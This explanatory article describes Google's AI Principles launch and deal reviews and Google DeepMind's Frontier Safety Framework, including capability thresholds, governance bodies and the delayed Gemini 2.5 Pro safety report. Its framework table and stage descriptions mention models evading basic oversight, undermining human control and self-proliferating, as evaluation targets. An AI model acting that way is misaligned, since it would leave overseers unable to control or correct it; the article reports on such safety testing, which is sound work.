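# Google's AI Principles reviews and its frontier safety evaluations

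## How Google reviews launches and deals under its AI Principles

Google has two separate systems for deciding whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) product or model. In the older system, which dates from 2018, employees judge planned products, research releases and customer contracts against the AI Principles, the company's published rules for developing and using AI. They consider what people will do with the technology, who the customer is and whom the use could hurt. The newer system, the Frontier Safety Framework, dates from May 2024. It has Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, test its most capable models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Google's public policy site also presents the two separately, listing a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle" and a framework for severe risks from advanced models.

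Nearly all public information about the AI Principles reviews comes from Google's own yearly progress reports, blog posts, a one-page summary and a set of slides. Journalists have documented the origin of the Principles and two early failures, but there is little independent evidence against which to check the rest of Google's account.

### From Project Maven to the Principles

The Principles followed a dispute over Project Maven, a military contract under which Google supplied the Pentagon with AI expertise for analysing drone footage. After thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, Google decided not to pursue the relationship and drew up the Principles, as ITPro reported in *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* (2019). 9to5Google (2019) also described them as a response to the Maven backlash. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021)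 dates the first work on an ethical charter to 2017, before the protest. Both accounts can be true, since the protest may have sped up work on a charter already in draft.

The text, which Google reprinted in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), has two parts. Seven aims come first. AI should benefit society by more than its foreseeable risks, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people (through feedback, explanation, appeal and human control), protect privacy, meet scientific standards, and go to uses that fit the other aims. Then come four kinds of application that Google promised not to design or deploy:

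- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google kept this list until it rewrote the Principles in February 2025.

Applying any of the four exclusions requires judgement. The "overall harm" clause requires weighing benefits against risks, because Google allowed itself to proceed where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The weapons clause turns on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", which leaves it unclear whether the clause covers a general-purpose tool that an army buys. The surveillance clause depends on norms, and Google conceded in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that norms differ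 between cultures, regions and periods. For the seventh aim, Google listed four things to weigh, which it repeated in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023): how close the main use is to a harmful one, whether the technology is unique or widely available, how large its effect will be, and whether Google is supplying a general tool, integrating one for a customer or building something to order.

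### Who reviews

Six months after publishing the Principles, Google announced a formal structure for reviewing new projects, products and deals. Kent Walker, then senior vice president of global affairs, wrote the announcement, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. The announcement described three groups. A Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and initial assessments. Its members, some of them part-time, included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and advisers on policy and privacy. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed technical and business knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including any that would affect several products.

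Google later wrote that the Responsible Innovation team began with about half a dozen full-time employees. By the time of the 2019 report, the senior experts had the authority to make launch decisions.

By 2021 Google had changed the tiers. Product teams, with their own specialists in privacy, user experience and abuse, now formed the bottom tier. The Responsible Innovation team shared the middle tier with committees for particular businesses, including Google Cloud, consumer hardware and health. The executive council, which the 2021 report calls the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), formed the top tier. The senior experts no longer had a tier of their own. As a result of the new arrangement, the people best placed to spot a problem early often work for the team that wants to launch.

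### One review, step by step

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. The company's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes a case from that year that shows what happens at each step.

Any employee may request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or idea. The central team also looks through upcoming research and customer deals and selects projects with heightened risk for review. In one case, a Google researcher requested a review of how to publish work done with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They had found five kinds of attack that fool a leading detector of deepfakes, which are realistic faked images or videos of a person.

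In the analysis, reviewers work out which Principles apply, estimate benefits and harms, look for precedents and consult specialists. In this case, the main concern was that the paper would teach forgers to evade detectors, but developers could also use the findings to make detectors more robust. The reviewers decided that the paper could go ahead, and the researchers presented it at a workshop on media forensics. The adjustment was to withhold the model used in the study so that nobody could use it against detectors in use.

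Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for Japan's communications ministry, places adjustment before decision, so reviewers judge a plan that the team has already revised. In the other version of the process, reviewers approve a plan and require changes to it, which somebody then has to enforce. Google labels both versions high-level summaries and notes that every review is unique, so reviews probably happen in both orders. According to the 2020 report, leaders sign off on the agreed changes, which then become part of the product's development plan.

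#### Rating the risk

In 2018 reviewers assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst cases for each product or deal. In 2022 Google described a fuller risk assessment framework, which defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers start with "inherent risk", the risk before any safeguards, and use it to set priorities. They also consider the harm of not launching. For example, a tool that helps specialists diagnose disease may raise fairness and privacy concerns, but withholding it can also harm patients.

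The published description attaches no numbers to these terms, so an outsider cannot tell where low risk ends and medium risk begins. Multiplying likelihood by magnitude also works better for some harms than others. Reviewers can estimate how often a translation tool will pick the wrong gender, but they have to guess the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a very small guess can cancel out a very large magnitude. The harms Google's 2023 report listed for these reviews were mostly countable: unfair bias and stereotypes, poor product experiences, and social harms such as the spread of misinformation. The report covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking, in a separate chapter on Google DeepMind's research.

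Reviewers also use guides to particular topics. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was piloting one for surveillance, the exclusion in the AI Principles that depends most on contested norms. Reviewers first consider the end use (targeted or mass surveillance, at home, at work or in public), then the user (a government, a company or an individual), and then possible safeguards, such as a contract term requiring face blurring. With help from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, Google decided that any acceptable use must at least be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Reviewers used the draft guide to review Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land cover from satellite images, and concluded that its social benefit outweighed the potential harm.

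#### Precedent

Google compares its use of earlier decisions to case law. The central team keeps a library of past cases and revisits them as new solutions emerge. It also consults outside references, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index.

Google's company-wide policy on text-to-speech software grew out of precedents set in individual reviews. In the first year, a research group had written a paper on a system that could learn a new voice from little data. The system could help people who had lost their speech to illness or surgery, but fraudsters could also use it to imitate a victim or defeat a voice-activated lock. According to Google's 2019 account, the reviewers found the potential for misuse limited because the system needed better recordings than random internet clips would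 supply, and listeners could still tell the imitation from the speaker. The group could publish the paper, but Google would not release the models or the code for making them from arbitrary recordings. Several later text-to-speech reviews went to the executive council, which turned the pattern of decisions into the policy. The slides for the Japanese ministry give the results: research can be published with cautionary language, products need the user's consent, and openly releasing the model risks malicious use.

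The analogy with case law is limited because courts publish their reasons, whereas Google keeps its library internal except for the examples it chooses to publish. The reasoning can also become outdated quickly. A decision based on listeners being able to hear the difference no longer holds once they can't, so the promise to revisit old cases is important.

#### Three outcomes

Google's 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists three possible outcomes of a review: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. The published examples suggest that the second is the most common, and Google said in its 2022 report that most reviews end in approval for launch if the team applies the reviewers' suggestions. A common condition is a data card or model card, a short document that describes what a dataset contains or how a model performs. In a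 case Google reported in 2021, a research team wanted to label photographs of people by perceived gender and age range so that others could test image software for bias. The reviewers considered the sensitivity of the labels and required such a card. In the same year, reviewers refused to release models that generate photorealistic synthetic faces, because of the risk of deepfakes.

Conditions can also change during a project. When Google was testing two text-to-image models, Imagen and Parti, in 2022, it at first blocked all images of people, even for its own staff. Internal users complained, pointing out that competitors' models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed pictures of people as long as their faces were not photorealistic. This reduced the risk of deepfakes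 but did not address stereotypes. Early checks found that Imagen leaned towards lighter skin and, in its pictures of professions, towards Western gender roles. Google did not release it to the public.

#### What goes to the ATRC

The Responsible Innovation team decides ordinary cases. Google wrote in 2022 that new applications that might affect several product areas go to the ATRC, a council of executives that makes the final decision. Other documents add sensitive topics, urgent cases, and technology so new that any ruling will set a precedent. The council can order a team to change a project substantially or to stop it. Most of the grounds for referral concern a case's breadth or novelty, and none sets a level of severity at which a case must go to the council. A grave risk within a single product therefore reaches the council only if somebody judges it sensitive or complex enough.

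Google has disclosed a few rulings by its Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). In 2018 the council supported Google Cloud's proposal to withhold a general-purpose face recognition service. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and ruled that research could continue cautiously but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. LaMDA, a conversational model, had undergone eleven reviews by the 2022 report. The council completed two reviews of it that year and, according to Google, prioritized testing and guardrails over speed to market.

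### Google Cloud: reviewing a product and reviewing a deal

Google Cloud sells computing and AI to other organisations, so it has to judge customers as well as products. It set up two committees to do this. Google describes them most fully in the 2021 report.

| | Product review | Deal review |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits | A committee drawn from several functions | Four senior executives from different functions |
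| When | While Cloud is developing an AI product | Early in talks with a customer who wants custom AI |
| What members examine | The product's social setting, and its benefits and harms under each Principle | The customer's particular use |
| How they decide | Live discussion, leading to a plan for meeting the Principles | All four must agree; cases go higher when needed |
| What they can refuse | A product, or part of one | A custom contract |

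Unanimity is the only voting rule that Google has published for any of these bodies. Read literally, it lets any one member block either an approval or a refusal, so a divided committee presumably has to escalate the case.

Credit scoring is the best-documented example of the two committees working on the same problem. Google had regarded it as an area of concern for algorithmic unfairness since 2017. In 2019 the product committee considered possible products and concluded that a creditworthiness tool built with the data and methods of the day could disadvantage people by gender, race or membership of another marginalised group, contrary to the aim of avoiding unfair bias. It confirmed that view in mid-2020. During 2020 the deal committee assessed customers' requests for custom versions case by case and turned many of them down. Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until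 it could reduce the risks, and the pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 report. The reviewers turned down revenue, which is better evidence of their power than a chart of the review tiers.

Google defined the deal committee's remit as early customer engagements that use custom AI beyond the generally available products. Under that definition, the committee's four executives never review a customer who orders a standard product. The product committee has already examined the product, but without knowing who would buy it. Other checks partly cover these sales, but none involves a decision by senior staff about a specific buyer. The central team looks for risky customer deals in the pipeline, the terms of service forbid certain uses, and Google made training in the Principles mandatory for Cloud employees who deal with customers.

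A second Cloud case, AI Hub, shows how hard it is to review what outsiders will do with a platform. AI Hub was to be a repository where companies could share ready-made AI components, most of them from outside Google. Reviewers could not check every contribution against the Principles. The team instead designed the service to encourage users to vet each other's models, offered guidance on fairness, wrote specific terms of service and promised to remove problematic content. Google approved these safeguards and launched AI Hub before most of the content had arrived.

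### Fairness tests and specialist advice

AI Principles reviewers depend on tests run by others. The Product Fairness team, known inside the company as ProFair, examines products from the user's perspective to investigate known problems and find new ones. Its methods include focus groups and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Before Google Shopping introduced its Style AI feature in countries such as India and Brazil, ProFair held local focus groups, which helped the developers find more varied images and clothing. The team also spent nine months advising researchers on a dataset of physical landmarks, including how much training data each class of building should have.

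ProFair draws on trained volunteers from Google's offices around the world. Google counted 75 volunteers in the pilot at the end of 2021 and 423 a year later. Product teams can request a fairness test, and reviewers often make one a condition of approval. The number of consultations doubled in 2022.

A Privacy Advisory Council reviews all projects for privacy concerns, whether or not they involve AI, so teams do not have to volunteer for this review. For the Principles reviews, the central team consults Google's employee resource groups and experts in security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences, according to Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations*. By 2023 Google also had a dedicated AI Red Team, which attacks the company's models and products to look for security and privacy weaknesses and ways they could be abused.

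Google decides case by case when to consult outside specialists. BSR did a human rights assessment of a Cloud tool for recognising celebrities, and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, advised on the land-cover dataset.

### How many reviews, and what they missed

Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most cases fitted the Principles, but the company modified some and held back "a small number". It reported hundreds of projects for the first year in its 2019 report, and hundreds since the previous update in its 2020 report. The central team conducted hundreds of reviews in 2022. In 2023, as generative AI spread through Google's products, the number more than doubled to over 500.

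These numbers are hard to reconcile. If Google did slightly more than 500 reviews in 2023, then it did 250 or fewer in 2022, yet the 2022 blog post refers to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Either the years in between were far busier, or the larger figure includes reviews by Cloud and other product areas that the annual counts leave out. The annual totals also don't separate refusals from approvals, so they measure how much Google reviewed but not how strictly.

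For years, projects entered review largely because their teams requested it, with the pipeline checks as a backstop. In 2021 the ATRC ruled that every large language model must have a full review before launch, and in 2023 Google stated that it reviewed all generative AI projects.

When Google announced its first 100 AI Principles reviews, a spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China, had not gone through the new process. The company did not immediately explain why. Google may have classed Dragonfly as a search product rather than an AI project. Executives may also have kept it away from reviewers, since press reports at the time said they had bypassed normal procedure and kept legal and security staff out of the discussions. A review that starts with a request or a look through the pipeline will not catch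 a project whose sponsors conceal it. However, the process was only six months old, and one omission cannot show how often this happened later.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google (2019) said the council would supplement its internal structures in an advisory role, considering complex challenges and offering diverse perspectives. ITPro named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, and reported plans for four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions. By 5 April Google had ended the council, Android Authority reported in *That week-old Google AI ethics council?* (2019). A Google representative said that the company was "going back to the drawing board". According to Engadget's *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*, the problem was the choice of members,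 above all Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank with a long record of advocacy against LGBT rights. The plan for a public report ended with the council.

Google has disclosed very little about its internal council, the ATRC, which it describes as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. When Business Insider asked in 2018 who sat in the review groups, the company did not answer. The 2021 and 2022 reports include a few rulings that Google chose to describe, but not the members' names, the number of seats, any voting rule or any minutes. In a 2024 proposal, published in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), shareholders asked Alphabet's board to make its Audit and Compliance Committee explicitly responsible for making sure that management fully carries out the Principles. The committee's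 charter already covered privacy, security and human rights, and the shareholders wanted it to name AI as well.

The 2022 edition of the annual AI Principles report is the last in which Google describes the ATRC. In the 2023 edition, Google refers instead to "senior-management oversight" of new and emerging issues in AI, and to folding AI reviews into its general risk management. Google may have kept the council and only described its oversight more broadly.

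## How frontier evaluations enter the decision to release a model

In an AI Principles review, people judge a planned product, paper or contract, usually with some idea of who will use it. Frontier evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, before anyone knows all the products that will run on it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for this testing and for acting on the results. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), a trade press article, reports that version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest edition on the company's list five months later.

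The framework sets out the rules Google intends to follow. It contains no test results or records of past decisions, so it is weak evidence of how strictly Google applies them.

### What the framework covers

Google limits the framework to "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". It addresses other risks through its wider responsibility and safety practices, which follow the AI Principles.

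The framework leaves many risks to the AI Principles. It does not cover a chatbot that treats one ethnic group worse than another, even if millions of people use it, because Google has set no capability level for unfairness. It also does not cover a contract with a repressive government, unless the model involved has one of the listed abilities.

Google does not define "severe", although the whole division depends on that word. The glossary gives no threshold in deaths or money. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was more concrete. A model reached the weapons level if it substantially increased a poorly resourced person's ability to cause a "mass casualty event", and one of the cyber levels if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 (2025) replaced both tests with additional expected harm "at severe scale".

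In its blog post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. One argument for the change is that harm is what ultimately matters, and a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack may do little damage if defenders improve at the same pace. But outsiders could at least try to check a tenfold fall in cost, whereas they can't check "severe scale" without knowing where Google draws the line.

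The framework also applies only to frontier models, which Google defines as general-purpose models whose reasoning and ability to act as agents come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. A model can therefore be "frontier" even if it is less capable than a competitor's. Google treats different versions as one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same original training run.

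### Levels and warning marks

The main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google's analysts identify the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to a harm such as a biological attack, and then define the CCL as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks of significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches a TCL goes through a similar process of assessment and mitigation, scaled down to suit the smaller risk.

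An alert threshold is a warning level that Google sets just below a CCL so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between rounds of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, Google must look more closely and prepare, but crossing it does not mean that the model is dangerous. TCLs have no alert thresholds.

Version 3.1 has four domains, with five CCLs and two TCLs between them. The first domain covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN).

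| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN | CCL | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | CCL | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
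| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | TCL | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | None stated |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | CCL, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, as shown by actual use | 3 |
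| Machine learning research and misalignment | CCL, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security levels refer to a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Google added level 2+, which supplements RAND's level 2 with defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These defences include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a security team on call at all hours.

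Unlike the other levels, the acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development, so Google can confirm it only after the acceleration has begun. To judge how close a model is, the company may consider the pace of its own research as well as test scores. It argues that this is safe because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into using a Google model for AI research than Google does.

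### The five stages

Google's framework uses "we" for almost every step of the procedure, from identifying and assessing risks to mitigating and accepting them, and never names a team. Other Google documents provide some of the missing details.

The procedure starts with **risk identification**. Staff draw on Google's internal lists of AI risks, its own specialists and outside research to decide which risks could become significant or severe, then write scenarios for how each could come about. All later testing depends on the resulting domains, scenarios and levels. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a much wider catalogue of risks that includes privacy, transparency and accountability. According to the report, only a subset of these is relevant to test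 on the model itself, such as self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion.

If a danger is excluded at this point, it has no level for a model to cross. However, Google promises to keep looking for new domains, and it has changed the list before. In version 2.0 it removed autonomy as a separate domain, reasoning that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and in version 3.0 it added harmful manipulation.

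**Inherent risk assessment** comes next. As in the AI Principles reviews, inherent risk means risk before safeguards, but here testers compare the model's abilities with levels that Google has set in advance. Before Google first gives anyone outside the company access to a new frontier model, testers carry out a critical capability assessment. It centers on "early warning evaluations", each built around a threat scenario. The testers give the model extra tools and computing time, because testing the bare model would underestimate what a determined user, or a later product, could get out of it. The assessment records how close the model is to each TCL and CCL.

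Later versions of the same model get a lighter check. After a round of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one, staff look at the version's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. A full assessment follows only if the version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the difference could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk.

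Google once planned a stricter timetable. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The present rule has the advantage of requiring an assessment of every new frontier model before its first general release. Its weakness is that Google judges for itself whether each later version has changed enough to matter.

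The third stage is **risk mitigation**. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff work out how far it is from the CCL, with help from internal and external experts "as needed", and write a response plan. Most plans consist of security measures for the weights and deployment measures for the model in use. Deployment measures can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, verifying their identity, closing accounts, and paying outsiders to report flaws.

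Google can also use a response plan to change the alert threshold, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is sensible when a poor test has set off a false alarm, but it is also the easiest way to remove an inconvenient warning. An outsider could tell which had happened only if Google published the old and new thresholds and the reasons for the change, and the framework does not commit Google to doing so.

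In the fourth stage, **residual risk assessment**, Google estimates how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Testers attack the protected model to see whether they can bypass its refusals, and analysts consider how likely misuse is and what it would lead to. They write up the results and, if the model has reached a CCL, must add a safety case, a documented argument that its risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For example, they might cite high refusal rates and failed attacks on the safeguards as evidence that an attacker is unlikely to get useful help.

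When Google assesses misuse risks, it may also consider which models are available elsewhere. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. This is plausible for a single release, since an attacker could use the other model, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Every developer could point to its least careful competitor, and the risk each would accept would move towards that competitor's level. Google DeepMind recognises a version of this problem elsewhere in the framework, where it writes that its mitigations are effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

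**Risk acceptance** is the last stage. A model that has reached no TCL or CCL passes under the framework. If a model has reached a misuse level, "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before Google releases it outside the company. For the machine learning levels, the same condition applies to high-risk uses inside Google. The company must also protect the weights adequately, but the security levels in the table are only recommendations. Google can accept a lower level if it matches the protection of similar models, and can release the weights openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

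These rules cover models that have reached a level and models that have not, but test results may not show clearly which applies. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, its new model of autumn 2026, had reached various thresholds. It would be cautious to treat such a model as if it had reached the level, but Google's framework does not require this. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that it weighs safety against innovation when judging whether a mitigation is sufficient.

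### Who decides, in four editions

The framework has had four editions in 23 months, and Google changed the rules on approval in each new one.

| Version | Who approves | What they approve | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No body named | No approval step described | Google would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Bodies "such as" three named councils; for safety cases, an unnamed governance body | The response plan after an alert; the safety case before general release | The response plan may include a pause |
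| 3.0 (September 2025) | "The appropriate governance function" | The safety case before any external release | No release until the safety case is adequate |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "The appropriate governance function" | The residual risk assessment, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL | No release until the residual risk is acceptable |

Only version 2.0 of the framework names the bodies that might receive a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work), the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Google joined them with "and/or", so a plan might go to one or more of them or to a comparable body. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how Google carried out the framework.

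Version 3.0, published seven months later, has no governance section and omits all three names. Google restored the section in version 3.1, in three sentences and without the names. In it, Google says that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure, that it has allocated responsibilities across all levels of the organisation, and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures.

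The councils may well have continued to meet. In its April 2025 report to the OECD, Google called the Responsibility and Safety Council "Google DeepMind's governance body". It said the council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments of new abilities while a model was still in development, and later reviewed data from "assurance evaluations", after which its decisions "inform releases". The word "inform" does not make clear whether the council could stop a release or only advise on one.

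Some of the changes between editions strengthened the rules. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a limited preview could be released before approval. Since version 3.0 the requirement has covered external releases in general, and since version 3.1 models at the lower, tracked levels have also needed approval.

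However, Google has dropped an early check. Under version 2.0 of the framework, senior bodies had to approve the response plan as soon as a model crossed an alert threshold, while it was still below the dangerous level. Google still writes response plans under version 3.1, but the framework assigns nobody to approve them, and the first review it requires comes shortly before release. By then a company has usually spent heavily on the model and may have promised it to customers, so it has more to lose if the release is refused.

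Google has also dropped its explicit promise to pause. In version 1.0 it wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if it lacked suitable safeguards, though it kept the option of adding other protocols instead. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one. The current rules could still lead to a pause, because Google requires adequate security for a model's weights before developing the model further or releasing it.

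### The forums of 2026

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, two months before version 3.1, explains more fully who approves launches. Models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases". Applications, the products Google builds on those models, go through different checks, which the report lists as launch infrastructure (the internal systems teams use to submit launches), central reviews by risk experts, and several launch forums for particular kinds of application.

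The Launch Review forum is the only body that Google publicly credits with approving a model's release. It is probably all or part of the "appropriate governance function" in version 3.1 of the framework, though the framework does not mention the forum. In describing the forum, Google does not say who sits on it, how it votes or whether it replaced the DeepMind councils.

The same passage introduces the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers at Google and members of Alphabet's board of directors. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI. Its topics include technical safety and security, support for ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards. Unlike the AGI Safety Council, which could approve response plans under version 2.0, the AGI Futures Council is advisory,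 and Google gives it no part in approving a launch.

The council involves Alphabet's directors more closely in AI safety, but it provides weaker oversight than shareholders asked for in 2024. They wanted an audit committee with a duty to check management's work, whereas on this council managers and directors discuss long-term issues together.

In its passage on governance forums, Google says that expert reviewers, "guided by our AI Principles", confirm that AI launches meet the company's standards, so the Principles still have a place in launch reviews. Google does not mention a Responsible Innovation team there, or the ATRC, the executive council for hard AI Principles cases. Nor does it identify a successor to the ATRC for cases that the reviewers cannot settle.

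### From model review to application review

A model approved once can end up in dozens of products. Whether the frontier evaluations protect those products' users depends partly on what the application reviewers know about the model.

Google has described a few ways in which information about a model could reach the people working on products built on it. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says that Google publishes model cards for its most capable models partly to give developers the information they need to build on them. The report also describes "leadership reviews", in which executives with expertise in responsible AI study evaluation results, mitigations and risks before deciding on a launch. If the same executives review both the model and the products built on it, they can use what they learned in one review in the other.

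Under version 3.1, Google also monitors models after release and may revise a safety case in response to incidents. Material changes to the safety case go back to the governance function. Google told the OECD that it tests across products to find out whether a known problem in one application has appeared in others.

Google's model and application reviews cover different requirements. Google sets requirements for a model's training data, performance, policy compliance, safety, privacy and security. The requirements for an application depend on the product, its intended users and the kind of output. For example, an application that generates sound or video must include a robust way to mark its output as artificial, and one open to minors may need parental supervision. Application reviewers rely on the model review for the weapons and cyberattack tests rather than repeating them.

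Google has not explained whether application reviewers receive the critical capability assessment or the safety case itself, or only a model card, nor whether they can send a model back for more testing. These details matter because many safeguards in a safety case belong to the product. Suppose the Launch Review forum accepts a model because Google will verify users and monitor their accounts for misuse. Another team then wants to put the same model into a service that people can use without an account. Somebody has to notice that the original argument no longer holds. The framework lists the scope of a deployment among the factors in a residual risk assessment, so a careful team would reopen the question, but it does not make any particular person responsible for doing so.

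### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, about seven weeks after publishing version 2.0, and presented the model as its most capable yet, but did not publish a model card. When *Fortune* asked why, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google had still published no card when the article, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), appeared on 9 April.

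The spokesperson's answer fits the procedure Google described to the OECD later that month, in which the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews data from assurance evaluations before a release. But the spokesperson did not say whether the council had met, what the test results were, or whether the model had crossed an alert threshold. The journalists also asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, but got no answer. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Google may have followed every step of version 2.0, but nobody outside the company could tell at the time of launch.

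The missing card did not break any rule in the framework, because version 2.0 did not commit Google to publishing test results. The only disclosure Google aimed to make was to governments, if a model reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Version 3.1 kept that condition. A model that crossed only an alert threshold, or that reached a CCL but had good safeguards, would not meet that condition.

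The promises Google appeared to have broken were in other documents. Nolan and Kahn recount that the company signed a pledge at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitment exempts details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. That exemption might justify leaving parts out of a report, but it is hard to see how it would justify not publishing one.

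Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the magazine that nobody would accept a car or plane whose makers brought it to market first and looked into safety later. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which maintained that it had done the tests before the launch and was late only with the documentation. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made the more precise complaint that companies which had volunteered to publish safety reports were failing to publish them when they released their models. OpenAI had also recently published the report on its Deep Research model weeks after the launch.

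A delay of some weeks damages outside scrutiny, because researchers can't challenge a weak test or an optimistic conclusion until they can read it, and by then people are already using the model. Google did better with Gemini 3. According to its 2026 report, it published an account at launch of how it had tested the model against the CCLs and why it considered the model safe to deploy.

### How much the governance section leaves out

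*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal post by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the new governance section "thin". The post criticises Google for not saying who makes each decision, how it escalates hard cases, who can stop a release, or how it settles disputes between its own teams. It also objects that Google may involve outsiders "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, a competitor, has said that it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

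The writer considers version 3.1 an improvement overall and welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. However, the writer complains that Google has become more precise about risks but is still vague about decisions.

The framework partly explains how Google decides whether to release a model. The company's governance function must approve each external release, and Google must bring any material changes to a safety case back to that function. The February 2026 report names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves releases. At least once a year, Google reviews the framework and its adherence to it, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result.

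Google may also have a practical reason for writing "the appropriate governance function" instead of naming a body. The councils in version 2.0 lasted for one edition, and a company that reorganises often would have to keep correcting a more specific text. Google could avoid this by listing the current names and powers on a separate page, which it could update without changing the framework.

Google has published no rule for settling a disagreement between testers who think a safeguard is too weak and the executives responsible for Gemini who want to launch on schedule. It also has not said whether the testers can appeal to anyone above the Launch Review forum. It has been more open about Google Cloud, where it published the rule that the deal committee must decide unanimously.

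## Face recognition, 2018 to 2021: reviewers limit a product

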